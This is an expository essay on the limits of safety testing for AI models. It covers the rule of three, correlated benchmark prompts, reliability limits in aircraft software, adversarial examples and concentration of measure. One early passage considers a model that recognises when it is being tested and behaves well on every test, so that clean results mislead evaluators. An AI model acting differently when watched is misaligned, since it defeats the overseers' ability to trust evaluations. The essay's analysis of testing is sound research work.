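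Kaur describes safety benchmarks as "instruments with a computable resolution". She accepts the criticisms of them but calls it an overcorrection to conclude, as some critics have, that they are close to worthless. She compares benchmarks with drug trials, which continued after disasters such as thalidomide but were then required to be large enough for the claims they were meant to support. Similarly, a laboratory can work out before a test which claims a clean result would support.

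The reply succeeds for common failures. For rare ones, Kaur largely agrees with the critics and argues that the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence, such as tests that better distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones. Suppose a red-team campaign would elicit the harm from 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If unsafe models fail at a rate of 0.001 and acceptable ones at 0.0005, a campaign that finds no harm is as strong evidence that a model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean prompts. Kaur chose the campaign percentages as an illustration, and they are difficult to measure for a real campaign.

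### When the draws are not independent

The formula (1 − p)ᴺ is valid only if the draws are independent. Benchmark prompts are often written from shared templates, and a model that handles one prompt from a template will probably handle the others. In the extreme case, 10,000 prompts might come from 100 templates, with all the prompts from each template passing or failing together. The test then contains only 100 independent draws, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 in 100 instead of 3 in 10,000.

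For milder cases, Kaur uses a standard correction from survey sampling, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 274 independent prompts, fewer than the 299 needed at a harm rate of 1 in 100. The correction is approximate, but positive correlation always makes a clean result more likely at a given failure rate, and therefore less informative.

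Testers also have to decide what counts as one draw. Anthropic reported that when it sampled five answers from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts, four prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur points out that this result allows an estimate of how many prompts can produce a harmful answer, but not of how many answers are harmful, which is what users experience.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of total dependence, in which a hidden variable, set once at the start of a series of attempts, determines whether they all succeed or all fail. If the variable has a 1% chance of making them succeed, two attempts will both succeed in 1 series out of 100, compared with 1 in 10,000 if each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success. The same dependence makes tests unreliable, because if the variable instead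 has a 1% chance of making the model fail every time, a series of 10,000 tests will show no failures 99% of the time. Independent tests with a 1% failure rate would almost never do so. A model that recognises when it is being tested could create this kind of dependence, because one decision to behave well would affect every answer.

The paper is mainly about AI agents that might complete a dangerous task in several steps. Testers start the agent at each step and record whether it gets through. Suppose there are four steps and the agent fails all ten tests at each. The paper calculates how many attempts the agent could make in use while testers remain 97.5% confident that its overall chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. The limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent's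 chances of success are never better in use than in the test, which the test cannot check.

### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers met this problem decades ago in software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the same formula and consider a system required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. At that rate, the first failure would be expected after about 1.14 million years of testing one unit, or 114 years of testing 10,000 units at once. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take three times as long, even if no failures occurred.

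Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument. They showed that an observer who starts out ignorant of the failure rate, and sees a program run for t hours without failure, should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. The same result holds almost exactly for a count of tests, so after 10,000 clean tests the observer should give even odds that the next 10,000 inputs will also be clean. A service with a billion queries a day handles that many in under a second.

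An observer with a strong prior belief in the program could expect a longer run, but most of the confidence would come from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini point out that someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million hours without failure must essentially have believed in the million hours from the start.

Fixing failures as they appear has diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less. Each fix can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the changed program requires a new period without failures.

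Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. A few million tests of each version would then seem to establish a failure rate too low to confirm by direct testing. Butler and Finelli object that independence must itself be tested, which takes as long as testing the whole system. They also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Neural networks share failures too. In the 2013 experiments on handwritten digits, changes chosen to make one network misclassify an image also caused errors in some of the other networks.

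The argument has changed little since. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, calculate that sampling alone needs about 3 billion runs without a failure to certify a failure rate of one in a billion. Looking back on their paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They wrote that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, so more of the doubt now came from the test equipment and the procedure that decides whether an output is correct. The rule of three assumes that this procedure catches every failure. If an automatic judge overlooks half of a model's failures, 10,000 clean tests rule out only failure rates above 6 in 10,000, instead of 3 in 10,000.

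## Why a real model's failure set cannot be both dense and of measure zero

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) defines a classifier for which the comparison with the rational numbers is literally true. It sorts real numbers into positive and negative, and misclassifies all the rational numbers and no others. It therefore passes tests on numbers drawn uniformly from any interval, even though it has failures arbitrarily close to every number.

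Tanay and Griffin ask why a deep network would learn such a strange rule, and what mechanism would create the scattered failures. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested only that deep networks are highly non-linear. The statistician Cosma Shalizi recorded a similar doubt in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks"* (2014), from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University. Martin Azizyan, a participant, remarked that a model could get a dense set of inputs wrong without affecting its average error. Shalizi agreed, but suggested it would be hard to prove that there is "a countable dense subset of adversarial dogs".

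A real classifier's failure set cannot be both dense and of measure zero. There are three separate arguments for this, based on the continuity of the model's scores, the finite size of the network, and the finite number of digital pictures.

### Continuous scores

An image classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. In most networks the scores are continuous, meaning a small enough change to the image changes them as little as you like.

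Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a cat "truck", and the score for "truck" is 2 points higher than the score for "cat". This is a strict failure, because a wrong label beats the true one outright. Suppose also that the gap between the two scores changes by at most 100 points per unit of Euclidean distance. Then "truck" still beats "cat" on every picture within 0.02 of this one, and if those pictures all show cats, they are all failures. In general, if the gap is m and it changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

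radius of the ball of failures ≥ m/L

Even if L is unknown, continuity guarantees that some ball around a strict failure contains only failures, provided the true label is constant nearby. The ball has positive volume, so a failure set that contains a strict failure cannot have zero volume.

Researchers have found such regions in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues gradually changed an image of a handwritten 4 in a direction chosen to cause errors, and the wrong labels persisted over long stretches. They concluded that space is not full of pockets that "finely tile the reals like the rational numbers". One digit and one network are weak evidence for a claim about the whole input space, but the continuity argument doesn't depend on this example. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) presents a method that finds large connected regions and proves that they contain only adversarial examples.

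Continuity also rules out density. If "cat" has strictly the highest score on a picture of a cat, some ball around that picture contains no failures. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, apply this argument to the training pictures of idealised networks that fit their training data perfectly, and regard it as refuting the comparison with the rationals. The 2013 searches gave upper limits on the distance from a picture to its nearest failure, and by continuity this distance is greater than zero.

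The argument gives little information about how common failures are. In the 3,072-dimensional cube of CIFAR-10 pictures, a ball of radius 0.02 takes up about 10⁻⁸⁶⁸⁵ of the volume. Photographs are not spread evenly over the cube, so the failure rate could be much higher, or it could still be far too low for any random test to detect.

Ties between scores are an exception. Suppose a model has one input x between 0 and 1, and the true label is always A. Let the score for A be |x − 1/2| and the score for B be 0, and let the model answer B when the scores are equal. This model is wrong only at x = 1/2, so its failure set has measure zero. Similarly, if the true label switches from A to B at 1/2, the model may switch at the same place and still be wrong at exactly 1/2. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) notes that a random draw has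 probability zero of landing on a decision boundary if the input distribution has a density.

Ties can be dense only if they occur at every input. If two scores are equal at inputs arbitrarily close to an input x, they are also equal at x, because the scores are continuous.

Continuity alone still allows a dense failure set with a small total length. One example uses U(0.01), the dense set of tiny intervals around all the fractions, whose total length is at most 0.01. Let the wrong label's score at x be the distance from x to the nearest number outside U(0.01). Let the right label's score be 0, and let the right label win ties. Both scores are continuous, and the failure set is exactly U(0.01). However, the two scores are tied on at least 99% of inputs, and the wrong label's score has infinitely many separate bumps, which no ordinary network can produce.

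### Finitely many pieces

Many image networks consist of *ReLU* units. Each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. A network with N units therefore has at most 2ᴺ patterns of active and inactive units. For a fixed pattern, every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The inputs that produce a given pattern satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, so they form a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides. Comparing the scores adds a few more linear inequalities, so the inputs that receive a given label form finitely many polyhedra. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) also starts from a high-dimensional space divided into a bounded number of labelled regions.

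Suppose that the true classes also consist of finitely many polyhedra. The failure set is where the region for one label overlaps a different true class, so it consists of finitely many polyhedra too. Each of these either has positive volume or is flat, like a sheet of paper with no thickness. It follows that:

1. If the failure set has measure zero, all its polyhedra are flat.
2. A flat polyhedron is nowhere dense, and so is a finite union of nowhere dense sets.
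3. A failure set of measure zero is therefore not dense in any region.

Suppose instead that the failures are dense in some region. Finitely many polyhedra can come arbitrarily close to every point of the region only if they fill it, except for some of their faces, which have no volume. The model would then fail on almost every input in the region, and a random test there would reveal this immediately. The rationals can be dense and still have measure zero because they are a union of infinitely many points.

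In a model with one input between 0 and 1, two labels and a single layer of N ReLU units, more closely spaced failures require more units. The difference between the two labels' scores has at most N kinks, so it has at most N + 1 straight pieces, and each piece can cross zero at most once. If the true label is constant, a model that is right about most inputs but has a failure within 0.001 of every input needs about 500 separate failure intervals. Each interval has a crossing at each end, so the model needs about 1,000 units. Failures within 0.0001 of every input would require ten times as many.

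Deep networks can produce many straight pieces with fewer units than shallow ones. Two ReLU units can compute a "tent" function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it 20 times in a row takes 40 units and produces more than a million straight pieces. The spacing of a network's failures can therefore be extremely fine, but any given network has a limit to how fine it can be.

Fine spacing isn't needed to explain the 2013 results. A linear classifier for ten digits divides the input space into at most ten regions, none with dents or holes, yet small, deliberately chosen changes to the inputs reduced one such classifier's accuracy to 0%. Goodfellow and colleagues add that it would be surprising for different networks to share so many failures if those failures occurred only at very precise locations. They altered digits to fool a deep network, then tested a simple linear classifier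 on the same altered digits. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

Many recent networks use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so their regions have curved sides. The argument still works if the set E of all ties and true class boundary points has zero volume. E is closed, meaning it contains all its limit points, so every point outside E has a ball around it that also lies outside E. If the ball is small enough, the model is either right everywhere in it or wrong everywhere in it. A failure set of measure zero contains no balls, so it must lie inside E. A closed set with zero volume is nowhere dense, so the failure set is nowhere dense too.

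The condition on ties is mild. The common smooth functions tanh and GELU have convergent power series, and if a network uses only functions like these, two scores that are equal on a set of positive volume are equal everywhere. Scores can also jump in some models. For example, a mixture-of-experts model sends each input to a few of its sub-networks, and its scores can jump where that choice changes. If these places also have zero volume, adding them to E does not affect the argument.

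### Finitely many inputs

The first two arguments treat colour values as real numbers. A standard digital picture stores each value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, so there are 256³⁰⁷² possible CIFAR-10 pictures, or about 10⁷³⁹⁸.

Any two different pictures differ by at least 1/255 in some value, so no picture has a neighbour closer than that. A dense set must therefore contain every picture, which means that if the failures were dense, the model would fail on everything.

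Measure zero is just as restrictive. If every picture has some chance of being drawn, each has positive probability, so the failure rate is zero only if there are no failures. For a uniform draw, the smallest possible failure rate above zero is about 10⁻⁷³⁹⁸. (Text prompts with no length limit are different, because there are infinitely many of them.)

Classifiers usually convert the stored values to 32-bit numbers, and attack programs often search among these finer values, but there are still at most about 10²⁹⁵⁹² combinations. The usual formats also store every number as a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of two, so all of them are rational. If someone ran Tanay and Griffin's classifier in such a format, it would be wrong about every nonzero number, and the first random test would expose the failure.

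### Failures outside the data

A failure set can have positive volume and still have probability zero, if the input distribution never produces the inputs in it. Tanay and Griffin suggest that something like this causes adversarial examples. In their picture, the training and test data lie on a thin surface inside the input space. The boundary between two of the model's labels crosses this surface in the right place, but tilts so far that it runs close to the data on both sides.

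For example, let the inputs be pairs of numbers (a, b) between −1 and 1, and let the true label be the sign of a. Suppose b is always 0 in the data, and the model returns the sign of a − 100b. On this data the model returns the sign of a, so its failure rate is exactly zero. But it gets (0.5, 0.006) wrong, because 0.5 − 0.6 is negative, even though it gets the very close point (0.5, 0) right. On inputs drawn uniformly from the whole square, the same model fails 49.75% of the time.

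The failures in this example have probability zero under the input distribution, but they are not dense. The nearest failure to a data point (a, 0) is about |a|/100 away. Failures could come arbitrarily close to every data point only if the scores were tied along the whole surface on which the data lie. Standard training discourages such ties because it pushes the score of the right label above the others.

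Goodfellow and colleagues gave 10,000 samples of random static, which lie outside the data, to a network trained on handwritten digits. In 98.35% of cases, the network assigned a probability of more than 50% to some digit. If a confident answer about static counts as a failure, failures take up a large part of the input space. Whether it should count is debatable. Gal and Smith object to assuming that every input has a correct class, because a completely blank image would then have one too.

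Gal and Smith also tested whether attacks move pictures away from the data. They built a set of artificial digits whose probability density they could calculate, and found that the density fell on average as an attack altered the digits. However, a low density is still greater than zero. Camera noise also shifts real photographs slightly in many directions, so a perfectly thin surface is an idealisation.

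### Outcomes that interleave at every scale

The arguments about continuity and finite pieces depend on the regularity of the true labels as much as on the regularity of the model. Suppose a model returns the sign of a number, but the true labels are reversed for rational numbers. The model is very simple, yet its failure set is the non-zero rationals. The labels of photographs can't behave like this, because they come from people, who cannot see arbitrarily small differences.

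Some mathematical systems do have outcomes that interleave at every scale. The *basin* of an outcome is the set of starting points that lead to it when one applies a rule over and over. A basin is *riddled* if it has positive measure but contains no open region, so that every starting point in it has others arbitrarily close that lead elsewhere. Fakhari, Homburg and van Strien (2026), in *Intermingled basins*, trace the idea to a 1992 paper by Alexander, Yorke, You and Kan. Kan (1994), in *Open sets of diffeomorphisms having two attractors*, gives an example simple enough to write in one line:

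(x, z) → (3x, z + cos(2πx) · z(1 − z)/32)

Here x is a position around a ring, so only its fractional part matters, and z is a height between 0 and 1. Each step triples x and moves z up or down a little, depending on cos(2πx). Near z = 0, a step multiplies the height by about 1 + cos(2πx)/32. A rise and a fall of the same percentage leave the height slightly lower (1.03 × 0.97 = 0.9991), so most points near height 0 drift towards 0. By symmetry, most points near height 1 drift towards 1.

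Some positions behave differently. Tripling x = 0 gives 0 again, and the cosine there is 1, so points at x = 0 between the two edges always rise. Tripling x = 1/2 also gives 1/2 again, but the cosine there is −1, so points at x = 1/2 between the edges always fall. Every interval of positions contains some that reach 0 after enough triplings and others that reach 1/2. Kan proves that every open region contains a positive area of points that end at height 0 and a positive area of points that end at height 1. He also proves that these two basins together make up all the area. Both basins are meagre, so the points that belong to neither form a comeagre set of measure zero, like the set B constructed earlier.

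Suppose a network had to predict from x and z which height a point will approach. In any region where it gave the same answer everywhere, it would be wrong for a positive share of the points in every part of that region. Its failures there would be dense but have positive measure, so random sampling would find them.

A network could not reproduce Kan's basins exactly either, because they depend on what happens after infinitely many steps. After n steps, the height is still a continuous function of the starting point, so a model that ran the rule n times and then checked whether the height was above 1/2 would have a continuous score. If the true label were constant near a strict failure, that failure would again have a ball of failures around it.

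Riddled basins also require special conditions. Lai, Grebogi and colleagues (1996) explain that riddling can occur when there is chaotic motion within a part of the space that the system never leaves once there, as in systems with symmetry. In Kan's example, the edges at heights 0 and 1 are such parts. *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) notes that most ordinary systems have no such part, so riddled basins do not usually appear in practice.

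Neural-network training may be an exception, because networks have many symmetries. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves a network's answers unchanged. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, trained a network with four weights and found signs that its basins were riddled. The chance that two training runs with slightly different starting weights would end differently was proportional to the difference raised to the power 0.08, so halving the chance requires starting weights about 5,800 times closer together. They found similar signs in about 500,000 larger networks. But the interleaving is among starting weights. After training, the weights are fixed, and the finished classifier still has continuous scores if its layers are continuous.

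### Failures that spread as training data grow

*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) offers a possible answer to Tanay and Griffin's question about a mechanism. It considers a classifier that reproduces every label in its training data, including some that are wrong. It also assumes that the classifier is *consistent*, meaning that its answers approach those of the best possible rule as the number of training examples n grows.

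One of their examples is a weighted vote among the nearest training examples, in which an example's weight grows without limit as the input approaches it. A wrongly labelled example therefore decides the vote in a small region around itself but has little influence farther away. As the number of training examples, n, grows, the total probability of these regions tends to zero. Yet for any fixed distance, when n is large enough, it is very likely that every possible input has a failure within that distance. The proof covers the input space with finitely many small balls and takes n large enough that each ball very likely contains a wrongly labelled training example.

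No single trained model has a failure set that is both dense and of measure zero. For any finite number n of training examples, the weighted-vote classifier has finitely many wrongly labelled examples, each with a region of positive volume around it. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, compares these regions to raisins in bread, which are everywhere but take up little room, and describes them together as a dense set of measure zero as n goes to infinity.

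The failure sets also need not converge to a final set as n grows. Belkin and colleagues cite a result about a related method whose predictions never converge at any fixed input when the labels are noisy. They conclude that any given input would be misclassified at infinitely many values of n, even though the failure rate tends to zero.

The theorem also does not specify how much data a model would need in practice. Suppose the only failures were the wrongly labelled training pictures. A cube that extends 8/255 in each direction from one of them takes up at most about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴ of the CIFAR-10 input space. It would therefore take at least about 10³⁶⁹⁴ wrongly labelled pictures to have one within 8/255 of every possible input, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures. Coming close to every realistic photograph would take fewer, since most possible inputs look like static.

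## How a tiny failure set can lie close to almost every input

A real model's failures can satisfy two weaker conditions, which are also all that the 2013 experiments supported. The first replaces "dense" with *r-dense*, meaning that the set has a member within distance r of every point, or *almost r-dense*, meaning that this holds for all but a stated small fraction of points. The second replaces "measure zero" with a failure rate p so far below 1/N that N random tests will very probably find no failures.

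One way to meet both conditions is to scatter many tiny patches of failures everywhere, as U(0.01) does on the line. But in some high-dimensional spaces, every failure set of a given size lies close to almost every point, even if all the failures are in one place. This happens because of a property of these spaces called *concentration of measure*.

### Most of a sphere is near its equator

The unit sphere in n dimensions consists of the points (x₁, ..., xₙ) whose squared coordinates add up to 1. If we draw one of these points uniformly at random, each squared coordinate averages 1/n by symmetry, so a typical coordinate has size about 1/√n. Klartag's lecture notes *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets* (2025) show that for large n, a single coordinate very nearly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n.

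With n = 500, x₁ has a standard deviation of 0.045. If x₁ measures height above the equator, about 95% of the sphere's area lies within 0.09 of the equator. On an ordinary globe, the same band holds only 9% of the area. Nearly all of the high-dimensional sphere's area lies near the equator, whichever point we call the pole.

The equator divides the sphere into two halves, so almost every point in the northern half is close to the southern half. Concentration of measure is the more general fact that almost every point is close to any set that covers at least half the sphere, whatever its shape.

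This generalisation relies on an *isoperimetric inequality*. In the classical version, the circle has the shortest perimeter of all flat figures with a given area. Adding a thin border to a figure increases its area by about the perimeter times the border's width, so the circle also gains the least area. Paul Lévy found that on a sphere, the figure that gains the least is a *spherical cap*, the piece that a flat cut slices off. If we enlarge any set on the sphere by adding all the points within distance r of it, the result has at least as much area as a cap that started with the same area and was enlarged in the same way.

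### The bound on the distance to the nearest failure

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used Lévy's inequality to limit how far away a model's failures can be. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere and the failure rate is p, at most one half. Write z(p) for the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The argument has three steps:

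1. Suppose the failures form a cap, consisting of all points with x₁ above some height h. Since x₁ is nearly normal with standard deviation 1/√n, a cap with probability p has h ≈ z(p)/√n.
2. A point at height x₁ below the cap has to rise by h − x₁ to reach it. Near the equator the surface runs almost parallel to the axis, so the distance is also about h − x₁. The average of x₁ is zero, so the average distance is about h.
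3. Now let the failures have any other shape. By Lévy's inequality, for every r, the share of points farther than r from a failure is no greater than it was for the cap. The average distance is the sum (strictly, the integral) of these shares over all r, so it is no greater either.

Therefore, whatever the model,

average distance to the nearest failure ≤ about z(p)/√n

(The paper's proof sketch includes an extra factor of √2 in the second step. The curve that the paper compares with its experiments omits it, and that curve closely matches distances measured to actual caps.)

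For n = 500 and p = 10⁻⁷, z(p) is 5.20 and the bound is 0.23. For n = 150,528 and p = 10⁻⁹, z(p) is 6.00 and the bound is 0.015. The second n is the number of colour values in a 224-by-224 picture, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, although photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. For comparison, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that the distance between two random points is nearly always close to √2, or 1.41, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. In the second case, the average point is about a hundred times closer to a failure than to another random point.

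The table compares the bound with the number of random tests that would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Failure rate | Tests for a 95% chance of one failure | Bound, n = 500 | Bound, n = 3,072 | Bound, n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 0.10 | 0.042 | 0.0060 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 0.17 | 0.067 | 0.0096 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 0.23 | 0.094 | 0.013 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.015 |
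| 10⁻²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁰ | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.024 |

The bound on the distance to the nearest failure grows very slowly as failures become rarer, because z(p) grows only like the square root of 2 ln(1/p). In 500 dimensions, doubling the bound from 0.23 requires cutting the failure rate from 10⁻⁷ to roughly 10⁻²⁵.

By the same calculation, when n = 500 and p = 10⁻⁷, at least half of all points have a failure within about 0.23. At least 99% have one within about 0.34, so the failures are almost 0.34-dense. Yet a million random tests would find no failures about 90% of the time.

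This effect does not occur in three dimensions. If the failures form a cap covering 1% of a sphere of radius 1, the average distance along the surface from a random point to the cap is 1.37, close to a quarter of the way round. In 500 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the area reaches almost to the equator, and the average distance is 0.10.

### The concentric-spheres experiment

Gilmer and colleagues also trained networks on a task designed to fit this theory. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions, drawn with equal probability from one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network has to decide which sphere the point came from. Unlike with photographs, the input distribution is known exactly, every input has an indisputable label, and new examples are unlimited.

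The main network had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units. It trained on 50 million points, with 50 new points at each of a million steps. The researchers then tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere and found no errors. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below 1.5 in 10 million with 95% confidence.

The search for failures near a given point moved the point in small steps that increased the network's loss, stopping at the first error. Rescaling the point to its original length after each step kept it on its own sphere, so its true label could not change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

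These failures lie within the data distribution, unlike those in Tanay and Griffin's explanation. The distribution is uniform over each sphere, so an altered point is exactly as typical a draw as the point it came from.

Two-dimensional slices through the input space show how the network could look flawless. In a slice along two random directions, its decision boundary is close to the ideal circle halfway between the spheres. In a slice along two perpendicular directions found by the search, it classifies the outer sphere's entire circle as part of the inner sphere, but random points almost never fall near such a slice.

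The effect also depended on the dimension. In two dimensions, a network trained on only 100 points made no errors. The researchers repeated the full procedure with the number of dimensions, n, set to 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Below n = 100, the trained networks reached a point where the search, run from 100 random starting points, found no errors, though this does not prove that there were none. At n = 100 the average distance settled at around 0.7, and at n = 500 it soon settled at 0.18, even though the average loss fell below one billionth.

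To test the bound, Gilmer and colleagues needed networks that failed often enough for random sampling to measure the rate. They trained 60, using four random starts for each combination of three designs and five amounts of training data. The largest had eight layers and 29 million parameters. At several stages of training, they used a million random points to estimate each network's failure rate and 100 searches to estimate its average distance to an error. The measured distances were all close to z(p)/√n, so the networks' errors were about as far away as any model's could be at the same failure rate.

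That agreement covers only failure rates that a million samples can measure, and the main network fits it less well. It made no errors in 10 million tests on the inner sphere, which puts its failure rate there below 3 in 10 million. At that rate, the bound on the average distance to an error is 0.22, and a lower rate would raise it, but the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18. If the failures formed a cap at that distance, about 3 points in 100,000 would be failures, and the tests should have found about 280 of them. This network's failures must be more spread out than a cap, which makes them closer than the geometry alone requires.

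### A network whose failures can be checked exactly

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network simple enough to analyse completely. Their *quadratic network* has one hidden layer, in which each unit squares its weighted sum. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, the network's score for a point (y₁, ..., y₅₀₀) becomes

α₁y₁² + α₂y₂² + ... + α₅₀₀y₅₀₀² − 1

where the α's are numbers that depend on the trained weights. The network answers "outer" if the score is positive and "inner" if it is negative, so its boundary is an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched or squashed along each axis.

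The 500 values of α determine whether the network makes any errors on the two spheres. If any α is greater than 1, the inner sphere's point on that axis gets a positive score and the wrong label. If any α is less than 1/1.3², or about 0.59, the outer sphere's point on that axis gets a negative score and is also mislabeled. If every α lies between these two values, the ellipsoid fits between the spheres and the network makes no errors.

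The quadratic network was perfect when trained on 50 million points. When it was trained on only one million, it again made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but 394 of its 500 α's were outside the permitted range, and its estimated failure rate was 10⁻¹¹. These numbers come from a figure caption in the paper. One passage in the main text gives 325 and 10⁻²⁰, but a later passage repeats 10⁻¹¹ and gives the share of wrong α's as 80%, which agrees with the caption.

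A network can get most of its α's wrong and still be accurate because their effects average out. Suppose half the α's are 0.4 and the other half are 1.2, so that all 500 are wrong. For a point on the inner sphere, let s be the share of its squared length that lies along the second group of axes. Its score is then

0.4(1 − s) + 1.2s − 1 = 0.8s − 0.6

so the network fails only if s is above 0.75. In a random point, each half of the axes carries close to half of the squared length. The probability that one particular half carries more than three quarters is about 10⁻¹⁷. Yet moving from s = 0.5 to s = 0.75 only means turning the point through 15 degrees, a distance of 0.26. No feasible random test would find a failure of this network, and almost every input has one nearby.

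Gilmer and colleagues describe an even cruder shortcut, in which a model of this kind could ignore 62% of its 2,000 input coordinates and still have an estimated failure rate of 10⁻¹⁴.

Ordinary training does little to correct such mistakes. In another experiment, they started a quadratic network with every α in the permitted range and continued training it. The average loss on test points fell, but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the network had failures again. Training minimises the average loss over random examples, which hardly ever come near the failures.

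### How this differs from the rational numbers

The rationals are close to every real number only because of how they are arranged. If they were gathered into a single cluster, they would still have measure zero but would no longer be dense. On the high-dimensional sphere, the failures' positive measure keeps them close to almost every input, however they are arranged.

When p is zero, z(p) is infinite and the bound gives no information. The failure set could be dense, empty, or a single point about 1.41 away from a typical input. A long test could find no failures because there are none. It could also find none when the failure rate is 10⁻⁹, and then, if the inputs are uniform on a sphere and n is 150,528, failures must be close to almost every input.

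Unlike the rationals, a cap of failures doesn't come arbitrarily close to every point. With p = 10⁻⁷ in 500 dimensions, half of all points have no failure within a distance of about 0.23. This distance shrinks only if n grows while p stays fixed or falls slowly enough.

If p shrinks exponentially as n grows, the failures need not get closer. The cap of all points with x₁ above 0.5 has probability about 2 × 10⁻³³ in 500 dimensions and below 10⁻⁹⁴⁰⁰ in 150,528 dimensions. The average distance to it along the surface is 0.52 in both cases, because a typical point lies near the equator, which is 30 degrees from the cap. More generally, if p = e^(−cn) with c constant, then z(p) is about √(2cn), so z(p)/√n is about √(2c), which does not depend on n.

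### Other spaces

Three other papers from 2018 prove similar results without requiring the inputs to lie on a sphere. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) covers every space with concentration of measure. For a distance b, let a(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half of all inputs. The paper proves that if the failure rate is greater than a(b), more than half of all inputs have a failure within b.

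The proof is by contradiction. Suppose at least half of all inputs were "safe", meaning farther than b from every failure. By the definition of a(b), all but a share a(b) of the space lies within b of some safe input. The failures make up more than a(b), so at least one lies within b of a safe input, which is a contradiction. Applying the definition again, to the inputs that do have a failure within b, extends the result from half of the inputs to nearly all of them.

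When an input is made of independent parts, distance can be measured as the number of parts changed. Suppose an input consists of 10,000 independent random bits and the model fails on 1 input in 1,000. An inequality due to the mathematician Michel Talagrand, which the paper uses, then implies that at least 99% of inputs can be turned into failures by changing at most 340 bits in each.

These theorems prove only that nearby failures exist, and finding one could still be hard. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that for inputs made of n independent parts, an attacker can find nearby failures efficiently, as long as the failure rate does not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Random noise around an input still rarely hits a nearby failure, so the attacker has to choose where to look.

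The cube of possible pictures also has concentration of measure if every colour value is drawn uniformly and independently. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) states an isoperimetric inequality for the cube, which implies that at least half of it lies within z(p)/√(2π) of any failure set with volume p. For p = 10⁻⁷ this distance is 2.1, whatever the number of dimensions. Two random points in an n-dimensional cube are about √(n/6) apart (Klartag), which is 22.6 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. The distance of 2.1 is similar to the 1.74 that a CIFAR-10 picture moves when every colour value changes by 8/255, although nearly all the pictures in the cube look like static.

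Whether a failure is close to most inputs depends on how distance is measured. If a model fails whenever the first colour value is above 0.9999999, its failure rate is 10⁻⁷, and every input is within a Euclidean distance of 1 from a failure. But if no colour value may change by more than 8/255, as in RobustBench's main track, only about 3% of inputs can reach a failure. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees for the cube are weak when distance means the largest change to any single value.

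Their main theorem is about changed labels instead of a small failure set, so it applies even to a model with no errors. It assumes that the model assigns a given class to at most half of the cube, and that the probability density of that class is nowhere more than U times that of a uniform draw. A random member of the class is then either mislabelled already or within Euclidean distance ε of an input with a different label, with probability at least

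1 − U · e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

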